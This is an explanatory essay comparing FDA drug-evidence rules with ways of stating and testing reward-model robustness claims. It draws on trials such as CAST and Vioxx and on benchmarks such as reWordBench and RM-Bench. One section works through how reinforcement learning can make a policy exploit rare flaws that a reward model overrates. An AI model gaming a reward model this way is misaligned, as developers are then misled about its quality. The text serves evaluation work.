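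Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that he had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and less well in a second. He also asked why FDA needed a new policy when it had been able to accept one trial since the 1990s. A second trial can protect against practical failures as well as chance. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* supposes a 4% chance that a fault in storing or dispensing the drug spoils a trial's data. With two independent trials, the chance of losing both sets of data is 0.16%.

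Two trials give less protection against a wrong conclusion if they share a flaw, because both can be wrong for the same reason. FDA's draft makes this point and says that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than an exact repeat. For example, a company could test a diabetes drug in one trial on patients who only diet and exercise, and in another on patients who already take two or three other drugs. Positive results in both would also show that the drug works for more kinds of patient.

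The June guidance is still a draft. FDA marks it "Not for implementation" on its website, the comment period closed on 22 September 2026, and Clinical Supply Leader still described it as a draft on 3 December. The statute hasn't changed, but the law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft may leave FDA having to justify asking for a second trial, where companies once had to justify running only one. Leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

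FDA had been moving in this direction for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the number of studies supporting each approval had steadily declined, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. The draft therefore partly describes what FDA already does, though these findings don't show that the drugs approved on less evidence work less well.

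### Surrogate endpoints

A trial that counts deaths can take years, so companies often measure a surrogate endpoint, which stands in for the outcome that matters to patients, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. If researchers have validated the link between the surrogate and that outcome, FDA can grant traditional approval based on the surrogate. For serious diseases it can also grant accelerated approval on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate, and it generally has to run further trials to find out whether patients benefit.

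The label has to make this uncertainty clear. FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) asks companies to put the explanation directly after the approved use, where a doctor will see it. The label should state that the drug has accelerated approval, name the surrogate, and warn that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. Sometimes it should also name the benefits that nobody has shown. One of FDA's sample texts states that the approval is based on a reduction in the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, and that improvements in survival or symptoms "have not been established". The company removes or revises the warning if later trials confirm the benefit, and FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

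The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, showed how badly a surrogate can mislead. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. The FDA had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for certain rhythm disorders. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded CAST to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives.

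The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it worked went on to the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo. The drugs had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient who entered the comparison. Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in 1991, after an average of ten months:

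| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, mostly from the heart rhythm problems that doctors had hoped to prevent. No study of extra heartbeats alone could have revealed this, however large or well-run, because the drugs did suppress extra heartbeats. Researchers found the harm only by comparing deaths among patients who took the drugs and patients who didn't. Encainide is no longer on the US market. Flecainide is still available, with a boxed warning that 16 of 315 patients taking it in CAST died or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 309 on placebo.

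Accelerated approval can also leave an ineffective drug on sale for a long time. FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011 based on one trial of 463 women. In that trial, 20.6% of the women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 30.7% on placebo. The label warned that no controlled trial had shown a direct benefit to babies, such as fewer deaths, but doctors prescribed the drug anyway. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found almost no difference in births before 35 weeks (11.0% on the drug and 11.5% on placebo) and no benefit to the babies. FDA withdrew the approval in 2023.

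### The review of older drugs

Before 1962, a US company had to show FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. That year, Congress began requiring substantial evidence of effectiveness, including for drugs already on the market. FDA therefore had to review the claims for thousands of products it had allowed onto the market since 1938. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to carry out the Drug Efficacy Study, in which panels of experts assessed more than 16,000 claims. They used the published literature, FDA's files, evidence from the companies and their own clinical judgement. FDA made the final decisions.

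By 1984 the results covered 3,443 products:

| Outcome | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 2,225 | 65% |
| Not effective | 1,051 | 31% |
| Still pending | 167 | 5% |

Almost a third of the products failed, although doctors had prescribed many of them for years and companies had sold them with confident labels. The counts are by product, so they don't show how many claims companies had to delete from the labels of drugs that stayed on the market. "Not effective" also covered drugs that lacked adequate evidence of effectiveness, some of which may have worked.

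Some companies fought the decisions. Upjohn sold Panalba, a popular combination of two antibiotics. The expert panel found no good evidence that the combination worked better than one of its ingredients alone. Upjohn cited the drug's long and successful use. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance among doctors were not substantial evidence on their own. Doctors who see patients recover on a drug have no control group, so they can't tell how many would have recovered without it.

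The review was also slow. Some products were still waiting for a decision 22 years after Congress changed the law, and companies could usually keep selling them in the meantime.

### Failures after 1962

The evidence rules haven't prevented companies from hiding unfavourable results from doctors. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 by comparing FDA's files on 12 approved antidepressants with the medical journals. The files contained 74 trials. FDA judged 38 of them positive, and the companies or researchers published 37 of these. Of the other 36, which FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and 3 appeared as negative. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% in FDA's files. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the published trials than in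 FDA's data.

FDA's reviewers were in a much better position than doctors, because they had the results of all 74 trials. But a rule that requires two successful trials doesn't limit how many a company can run. If a company runs five trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 170, compared with 1 in 1,600 if it runs only two. So it matters that FDA, in its 2026 draft, tells reviewers to consider all relevant trials, including failed ones. Outsiders still have to wait for many results. Kaplan found that companies and researchers took longer on average than the one-year legal limit to post their results publicly.

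Trials before approval can also miss serious harms, particularly rare ones. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one major safety event, meaning that the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or FDA added a boxed warning or issued a safety communication. The first event typically came about four years after approval, so patients had been taking the drugs for years without knowing about the risk. Such events were more common among drugs with accelerated approval. They do not always mean that FDA made a mistake, since a drug can be worth using despite a new warning.

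One of the most harmful delays involved the painkiller Vioxx, which FDA approved in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck, which made Vioxx, favoured the second explanation. It added the results to the label in 2002. By the time it withdrew the drug in 2004, millions of people had taken it. The withdrawal came when a trial with a placebo group found heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on placebo.

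## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

Doctors who prescribed Vioxx had little chance of noticing the extra heart attacks among their own patients, because many older people have heart attacks anyway. A developer who trains a chatbot with a faulty reward model has a similar problem. Most of the scores look reasonable, and if the chatbot gets worse, the cause could equally be the training prompts, the software settings or the starting model.

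### What drugs and reward models have in common

When buyers can't judge a product by using it, sellers have little reason to find out how well it works. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. Carpenter and Ezell explain in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a regulator usually wants more proof than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests. They add that drug companies earn more from new products than old ones, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. Reward model developers have a weaker incentive, since a leaderboard gives them a reason to test only on its own benchmark.

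A pilot programme in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, shows how much a buyer can miss without a check. In the pilot, several companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Part of the companies' pay comes from the savings on denied requests.

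A seller who runs the tests can also choose which results to report. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a reward model, tests them all on RewardBench, and releases the one with the highest score. At a true accuracy of 93.1%, luck could add about 0.7 points to that score, though less if the versions tend to fail on the same items. Skywork's lead over its nearest rivals in 2024 was 0.2 points or less. Drug companies can select results too, but they can't easily hide a trial from the FDA, because they must register a new drug with the agency before testing it on people. Carpenter and Ezell note that AI developers may not document their internal tests in detail. A reward model card should therefore state how many versions and benchmarks the developer tried.

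Both industries also rely on proxies. A reward model's score stands in for human judgement, and its accuracy on a benchmark stands in for how well it will work in training. Skywork's smaller 2024 model scored well on RewardBench but made one policy worse, much as the drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths. A proxy can still be useful evidence. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on surrogate endpoints. But the developer should say which outcome the proxy stands for and whether anyone has tested the link.

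### Selection for the reward model's errors

A trial of a heart attack drug in 10,000 patients is a good guide to how the drug will work in similar patients, because heart attacks don't adapt to the drug. But reinforcement learning makes a policy produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, so a flaw too rare to matter in a test can become common during training.

Training a policy against a reward model can, in theory, make a rare flaw thousands of times more common, which doesn't happen to a drug's rare side effects as doctors prescribe it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a policy's responses has a flaw that raises the reward by one point, and all other responses get the same reward. A random sample of 1,865 responses, the number of prompts in RewardBench 2, would contain no flawed response 83% of the time. If a developer then trains the policy with the usual penalty for drifting from the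 original, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the extra point multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^10, or about 22,000, so the share of flawed responses rises from 0.01% to about 69%. Real training usually stops short of this optimum.

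Antibiotics are the closest comparison to reward models in medicine. The bacteria that survive treatment multiply, so an antibiotic that cured nearly everyone in its trials can fail years later, even though the molecule is the same. US antibiotic labels therefore advise using the drug only when bacteria are the proven or strongly suspected cause. FDA also keeps the thresholds for classifying bacteria as resistant on a website, where it can update them more easily than on each label. Resistance usually takes years to spread, while a policy can go through thousands of rounds of selection in a few days. But a reward model developer can watch the whole process in advance by training a policy against the model.

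A developer who recommends a reward model for training therefore needs evidence beyond accuracy on fixed responses. They have to train a policy on the model's scores and evaluate the policy's outputs as training continues, using human judges or an independent test.

### Tests that anyone can repeat

An outsider who doubts a drug trial needs thousands of patients and, often, several years to repeat it. But Skywork and NVIDIA publish the weights (parameters) of their reward models, so anyone with suitable hardware can test them. An 8-billion-parameter model can score a benchmark of 2,000 prompts in less than an hour on one data-centre graphics processor. A year after releasing its 2024 models, Skywork reported that they did poorly on restyled answers, but any user could have run the same test as soon as the benchmark was available.

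Simple benchmark claims about open models therefore need less formal review beforehand than drug claims, but the developer has to publish everything needed to repeat the test, including the exact version, data, prompt template and scoring rule.

Open weights don't make every claim easy to check. Nobody outside Skywork can repeat its comparison with human judgements unless they have the data, and repeating a policy training run costs far more than scoring a benchmark. Some developers also keep their weights private. If a benchmark contains wrong labels, everyone who runs it will get the same misleading result.

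### Versions that change within months

A drug approved in 2006 still contains the same molecule today. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's methods depend on this stability, which lets the agency combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same product. It is much harder to say when an AI model counts as a new product, because other developers can modify it after release. NVIDIA released three reward models in about nine months, and anyone can train the open ones further and publish the result under a similar name.

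Test results for one version of a reward model are not reliable evidence about another, even within a family. In Skywork's V2 series, a misleading style lowered the smallest model's score by more than three times as many points as the main model's. Developers therefore need quick tests they can rerun on every release, and a model card should state which version each result applies to.

Promises of later testing are also less useful for reward models because each version is short-lived. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. That delay is serious even for a drug that stays on sale for decades, and with a similar one, a reward model would probably be obsolete before anyone saw the results.

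### Expert users and indirect harm

Reward model users are mostly engineers, who can read a confidence interval and run code. Google's *Model Cards* describes today's cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers". Patients look for different information. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, participants were about 19 percentage points more likely to trust a medical AI device when told it had regulatory approval. External rather than internal validation added less than 3 points, although it is one of the first things an engineer should look for.

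The main part of a drug label, like a reward model card, is written for experts. But an engineer can examine every item in a benchmark, which a doctor can't do with the patients in a trial. Engineers therefore need different evidence, such as scores for every test item and examples of the model's wrong judgements. Their expertise doesn't reduce the amount of evidence they need, because it can't replace results that a card leaves out.

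Engineers choose the reward model, but the people it can harm are mainly those who use the chatbot trained with it. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice because its reward model gave higher scores to confident answers, that person has no way to know which reward model the developer used and can't report it. By contrast, a doctor who sees a rash after a new prescription can report the drug to the FDA. Developers could make faults easier to trace by naming the reward model in the chatbot's model card.

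Because the harm is indirect, developers also need to compare policies trained with and without the reward model, since its effect can differ between policies, as Skywork's training results showed. But the indirect route also helps, because a developer can test a trained policy and discard it before anyone uses it. The reward model's developer can therefore leave some tests to the policy's developer, such as whether the finished chatbot gives dangerous advice, if the card says that nobody has run them yet.

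### Proposals for labelling AI

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University propose "responsible use" labels for AI in health care, modelled on prescription drug labels. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. It would list the training data as "ingredients", along with completed studies, side effects, and approved and unapproved uses. For example, a developer might find that a model that suggests billing codes from patients' notes overbills for some conditions. The developer would disclose this on the label, and hospitals should not use the same model to decide who sees a specialist. Ghassemi also expects developers to build better models if they know they must disclose the limits.

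Much of this would work for reward models. A card could list grading finished answers as a tested use and reinforcement learning as an untested one. Ghassemi also wants the claims validated before deployment, possibly with help from government health agencies. However, she ties full labelling to models for "human-facing" settings. A reward model usually doesn't interact with the public, so a developer could treat it as exempt, even though its scores are used to train a chatbot that millions of people use.

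In *Could transparent model cards with layered accessible information drive trust and safety* (2025), Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue that model cards for health AI need to be part of regulation to be useful and safe. They also want cards to link to more detailed information and developers to improve them through user testing. An example in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, supports the argument for regulation. Meta's card for its LLaMA language model gave the share of training data from each source, but its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA points out that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

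Recent US rules on health software further support their point about user testing. From January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a warning for sepsis, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) removed this requirement in October 2026, effective 28 December. Nonalgorithmic reports that one of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened these model cards. Most public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also argues that fewer certification requirements will make it easier for new companies to compete.

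Voluntary cards can still help careful buyers. CHAI, a coalition that promotes a standard card for health AI, reports that hospital reviewers found its card a useful starting point but wanted information about monitoring and how vendors respond to incidents. This is weak evidence because CHAI was assessing its own card. A voluntary card does little to stop a developer from leaving out bad results, so Gilbert and colleagues' argument for regulation is strongest where a buyer depends on the seller's honesty.

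Google favours flexible cards because models differ. A card for translation software might cover slang, while one for software that identifies dog breeds might cover partly hidden dogs. NTIA objects that non-standard disclosures make models hard to compare. This conflict is easier to settle for reward models, since they all score or rank responses. Every card could give the claim, version, test, error bars and limits in the same form, and developers could choose perturbations to suit the use, such as typing errors for chat and renamed variables for code.

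### Evidence in proportion to the claim

Small developers may object that they would stop publishing reward models if they had to meet anything like the FDA's standard. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that under a pre-approval system, large companies can afford lawyers and survive delays, but startups, university labs and open-source developers can't. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, although it grants that a formal process is more predictable than ad hoc government decisions.

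One company drafted CHAI's card in three to four hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. Testing can cost far more than writing the card, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that experiments are also the main cost of drug approval. A university lab that can afford to train one small reward model may not be able to afford a dozen policy training runs to test it. If a rule required those runs, the lab might keep the model private, and nobody else could use it or look for its faults.

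One reply is that the evidence a developer owes should depend on the strength of the claim and the proposed use. Ghassemi takes this approach when she says that the disclosures in a good research paper are enough for a model that nobody intends to use in practice. Drug law also varies its demands, and asks for less evidence for a warning than for a claimed benefit. A similar scale for reward models might look like this:

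| Claim or proposed use | Evidence to match |
|---|---|
| Research release with no claim of robustness | Training data, known failures and a list of what the developer did not test |
| High accuracy on a named benchmark | Score with error bars, exact version and everything needed to repeat the test |
| Robust to typing errors when grading finished answers | Results on the same items with and without errors, and a limit on acceptable loss fixed in advance |
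| Suitable for best-of-N up to N = 64 | Independent judgements of the selected answers at several values of N up to 64 |
| Suitable for reinforcement learning | Repeated training runs on policies from several model families, with independent judgements of quality |
| More robust than a rival | Both reward models tested on the same items under the same conditions |

This largely answers the objection for a lab that only wants to share its work, because the lab can publish without running any policy training experiments. It helps less if a small developer's reward model is robust but the developer can't afford to prove it. Large companies would then make most of the strong claims, whether or not their models were better. Open weights reduce this problem, since a university or a customer could run the expensive tests and the developer could cite the results.

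The scale also needs a safeguard against labels that don't match how people use the model. NTIA describes off-label uses as those a developer doesn't intend but can predict. A developer who releases a high-scoring reward model "for research" can predict that others will train chatbots with it, so the developer should at least report in the card whether anyone has tested that use.

A developer could also avoid the duty to provide evidence by making no claims. The copies of NVIDIA's 2026 cards show no benchmark scores, and a rule that covered only robustness claims would require little more. Developers should therefore disclose known failures whatever else they claim. This adds very little work for a small lab, because it needs no new tests to report a fault it has already found.

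## Stating a claim and testing it on reworded and restyled inputs

Test results can't settle whether a reward model is "robust to style" unless the claim includes a limit on the loss of accuracy or a model for comparison. Suppose a model card described Skywork's main V2 reward model only as "robust to style". On RM-Bench, the model's accuracy falls from 97.0% at the easy level to 86.5% at the hard level, where the worse response has the more polished style. A critic could call that 10.5-point loss a failure, and Skywork could reply that the older InternLM2 loses 16.6 points.

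A test can refute a robustness claim only if the developer specifies the model version, the inputs, the perturbation, the metric, the margin and the comparator. For the same model, "robust to style" could become:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with the published weights and prompt template |
| Input population | English chat prompts, each with a better and a worse response |
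| Perturbation | Someone reformats both responses from plain paragraphs to Markdown (headings, bold type and bullet points) without changing the content |
| Metric | Share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score |
| Margin | A loss of at most 3 percentage points |
| Comparator | The same model on the same pairs before reformatting |

Each part of the claim prevents a misreading. Without the version, a reader might apply the result to the smallest V2 model, which is far more sensitive to style. The developer has to specify which responses change, because polishing only the worse response is a harder test than reformatting both. The claim also needs to name the comparator, because a model's performance can drop less than that of other models and still drop too much for the intended use.

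*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, defines a margin as "the largest difference that does not matter in practice". Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, because a developer who picks it afterwards can always pick one that the model passes. The audit cites FDA guidance on non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one.

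### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

A good reward model keeps its rankings when a change is harmless (invariance) and lowers its scores when a change does damage (sensitivity). Invariance alone proves little because, as *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out, a language model that wrote generic, template-like answers would look perfectly stable.

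Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two process reward models for both properties. They first rephrased solutions to math problems and made them wordier or terser. Scores from both models moved by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Then they paired each solution with an unrelated question, which should lower the score. The score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B typically fell by about 0.8, but the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly stayed high.

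The two models look equally good when tested only on rephrasing. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model penalised some of the damaged solutions heavily and missed many others, while the Skywork model penalised them more weakly overall, so the Qwen model wasn't simply the worse of the two. A developer should therefore match each harmless change with a harmful one of similar size. In the apple problem, rewording "splits the apples equally" shouldn't affect the ranking, but changing the correct solution to divide by two should lower its score.

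One model can also be more stable than another but less accurate. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text to rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5. They reworded the instruction but kept the recording of the robot the same. When they replaced words with synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both a failing and a passing score to 5.1% of recordings, compared with 27.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude's average error was larger, at 1.00 points against Gemini's 0.68. If a card reports only one of these measures, the choice of measure determines which model looks better.

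An invariance test also depends on the change being harmless. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a harmless change as one that keeps the substance of the responses and does not alter which one people prefer. Automatic rewriting can easily break this condition. Zang and colleagues print an example of a response that they lengthened for their tests. The original correctly works out that if a month starts on a Monday, the 23rd is a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. A reward model would be right to score the longer version lower, but the test would count this as a weakness.

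Jeung and colleagues show how a developer can check for such errors. They used three language models to check every paraphrase and discarded it if any of the three detected a change in meaning. They then compared these decisions with human judgements on 210 paraphrases. The filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that annotators flagged as changed, but also removed 17 that they accepted. Losing some usable test items is acceptable here, because a paraphrase with a different meaning would make the result impossible to interpret.

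### Rewording a familiar benchmark

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench items and tested ten leading reward models on the results. Seven were scalar models, including both of Skywork's 2024 models, and three were generative. Some transformations follow a fixed template, such as putting quotation marks around the text or adding a random web address. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech-to-text errors. A few are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a Python program.

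In RewardBench's math items, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong response always puts its answer under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one of the simplest changes they tested, and reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The mathematics was the same, so the models had been relying partly on the format.

The models' rankings also changed. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a developer who picked it for its RewardBench score would often have done better with another model on reworded inputs. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but still changed the raw scores a lot, which could make reinforcement learning unstable.

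Some of the 28 changes are less harmless than others. In one, Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the wrong one. The programs run as before, but a careful reviewer might reasonably mark down code with misleading comments. In their paraphrase test, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and they checked only a small sample by hand. Separate results for each change are therefore more useful than one average, because a reader can ignore the changes that seem unfair or unlikely.

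They also tried to train a more robust reward model. For each training response y with a target score s, they generated a paraphrase y′ and minimised

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))².

The first term rewards accurate scores, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The weight α, which they set to 10, controls the trade-off. The table compares this "regularised" model with one they trained in the standard way.

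| RewardBench category | Standard: original → transformed | Drop | Regularised: original → transformed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 15.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 16.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 9.2 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 20.7 | 84.9 → 69.1 | 15.8 |

Regularisation roughly halved the drop on Chat, from 15.3 points to 7.9. It lowered the score on the original items by 3.1 points and raised it on the transformed items by 4.3, so the regularised model is better for chat if more than about 42% of real inputs resemble the transformed items. A claim therefore needs to specify the input population it applies to.

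The Safety results show why a developer shouldn't report the drop alone. The regularised model has the smaller drop, but it is less accurate on both the original and the transformed items. Its drop is smaller only because it starts from a lower score. Wu and colleagues suggest that it scores lower because their training data didn't explicitly contain safety examples.

Although the training used only paraphrases, it also cut the average drop from the other transformations on Chat from 15.9 points to 8.3. On Chat Hard, however, the drop from paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points), so a developer who has trained a reward model on paraphrases still needs to test it on them.

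### Measuring a loss of confidence

Zang and colleagues' method, Reward Auditor, tests whether a perturbation lowers the preference probability of the better response. They call this probability the model's confidence.

The first step is to score every pair before and after a perturbation and subtract the new probability of the better response from the old one. Suppose this probability falls by 0.08, 0.15, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.06 on five pairs but stays above 0.5 each time. Accuracy is still 100%, but confidence has fallen by 0.09 on average.

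A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Only the one with five falls gives an average as high as 0.09, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. With hundreds of pairs there are too many combinations to list, so the software draws B of them at random. If c of these give a result at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). Unlike some standard tests, this test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and Zang and colleagues found that they often don't.

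A p-value doesn't show how large the harm is, so the method also calculates Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. In the example it is 0.09/0.045 = 2, which is unusually large because the five falls are so similar. A perturbation counts as a failure only if the p-value is low enough and the effect size is above a margin the user sets.

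Testing ten perturbations makes false alarms more likely. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports. It sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It then reports every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030 and the rest are above 0.1, it reports three failures, although four results are below 0.05. Zang and colleagues adapt the thresholds for changes to the prompt and changes to the response, because real harm may be more common in one group.

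One study tested 26 reward models on the chat part of RM-Bench, using ten perturbations. Its text reports that 21 models failed on both prompt and response changes, but its results table supports a lower figure. In the table, 15 models show statistically significant losses of confidence on both kinds of change, and another seven show them on response changes alone. Translating the responses hurt 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms hurt 20. Adding quotation marks to the prompt hurt only two.

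The results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B show how much a robustness claim depends on the perturbation. A positive effect size means the model's confidence in the better response fell.

| Change | Effect size | Significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | −0.382 | No |
| Markdown formatting | −0.489 | No |
| Synonyms in the responses | 0.449 | Yes |
| Translated responses | 0.549 | Yes |
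| Translated, longer and formatted responses | 0.171 | Yes |
| Typing errors in the prompt | 0.271 | Yes |
| Random web link after the prompt | 0.255 | Yes |
| Random username after the prompt | 0.188 | Yes |
| Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 0.143 | No |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 0.067 | No |

Skywork could cite these results to support a claim that longer responses and Markdown don't reduce the model's confidence on chat prompts, but not a claim that they have no effect, since confidence rose considerably in both cases. The synonym results would contradict a general claim of robustness to style. Whether the translation results would also contradict it is more debatable, because someone who asks a question in English may have little use for either answer in Chinese.

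The effect also depends on the subject. On programming tasks, synonyms caused no significant loss for the same model (0.126), but translation still did (0.368). Across the 26 models, confidence fell much less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

A model can pass every one of these tests without being robust. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter v0.2 model from 2024 was one of four that showed no significant loss on chat, yet it picks the worse response more often than the better one at RM-Bench's hard level. Its effect size for responses that were translated, longer and formatted was 0.192, larger than the 0.171 that counted as a significant loss for the V2 model. The method's null hypothesis is that there is no harm, so a lack of evidence against it counts in the model's favour.

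Zang and colleagues also tested whether these losses matter when the reward model is used to train a policy. With each of five low-risk-score and five high-risk-score reward models, they trained one policy under normal conditions and one with perturbed prompts and responses. They used GPT-5 to compare the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's risk score, the worse the perturbed policy did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.881, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of this result (−0.261, p = 0.47).

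This is good evidence that confidence contains information that accuracy doesn't, but it comes from only ten models at the two ends of the scale. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one and the order within each group had been random, the rank correlation would still have averaged −0.76. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether the method can separate two similar reward models. Zang and colleagues also based their margin for this experiment on its results, using the largest effect size that wasn't statistically significant. A developer who makes a robustness claim should set the margin before running the test.

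### Extra steps and reordered reasoning

Process reward models need their own perturbations because the number and order of steps can affect their scores. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on 4,687 chains of mathematical reasoning. They had put errors into about half of the chains they generated. They then added redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work, reordered independent steps, or inserted confident words such as "clearly".

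Redundant steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic. Suppose the chain's score is the average of its step scores. If a chain has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average of r′, the chain's score changes by

m/(k + m) × (r′ − r).

A robustness claim for a process reward model should state how the developer combines the step scores, because this affects whether repeating a step can raise the chain's score. The three steps of the wrong apple answer might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.63. Adding three restatements of the correct subtraction, each scoring 0.9, raises the average to 0.77, although the answer is still wrong. If the chain's score is its lowest step score, it stays at 0.1.

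Shihab and colleagues measured how often scores rose and, separately, how much the correlation between scores and correctness fell. The table shows the correlation before any change and the size of each fall.

| Process reward model | Original correlation | Fall after extra steps | Fall after reordering | Fall after confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
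| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

Developers need to check both the average score and its correlation with correctness. Extra steps slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, by 0.027, so a developer who checked only for inflated scores might have seen no problem. But the correlation with correctness fell by a third. Adding neutral filler lowered the correlation by only 0.012, so the larger drop came from the kind of step added, not just the extra length.

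The largest inflation was in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, where extra steps raised the scores of 47.6% of chains by more than a tenth. The threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts even though it would rarely change a decision.

RLHFlow-PRM looks the most robust in the table because its scores were almost unrelated to correctness even before the perturbations. A developer could truthfully report that reordering does not harm this model, so the card should always give the original accuracy or correlation next to the change.

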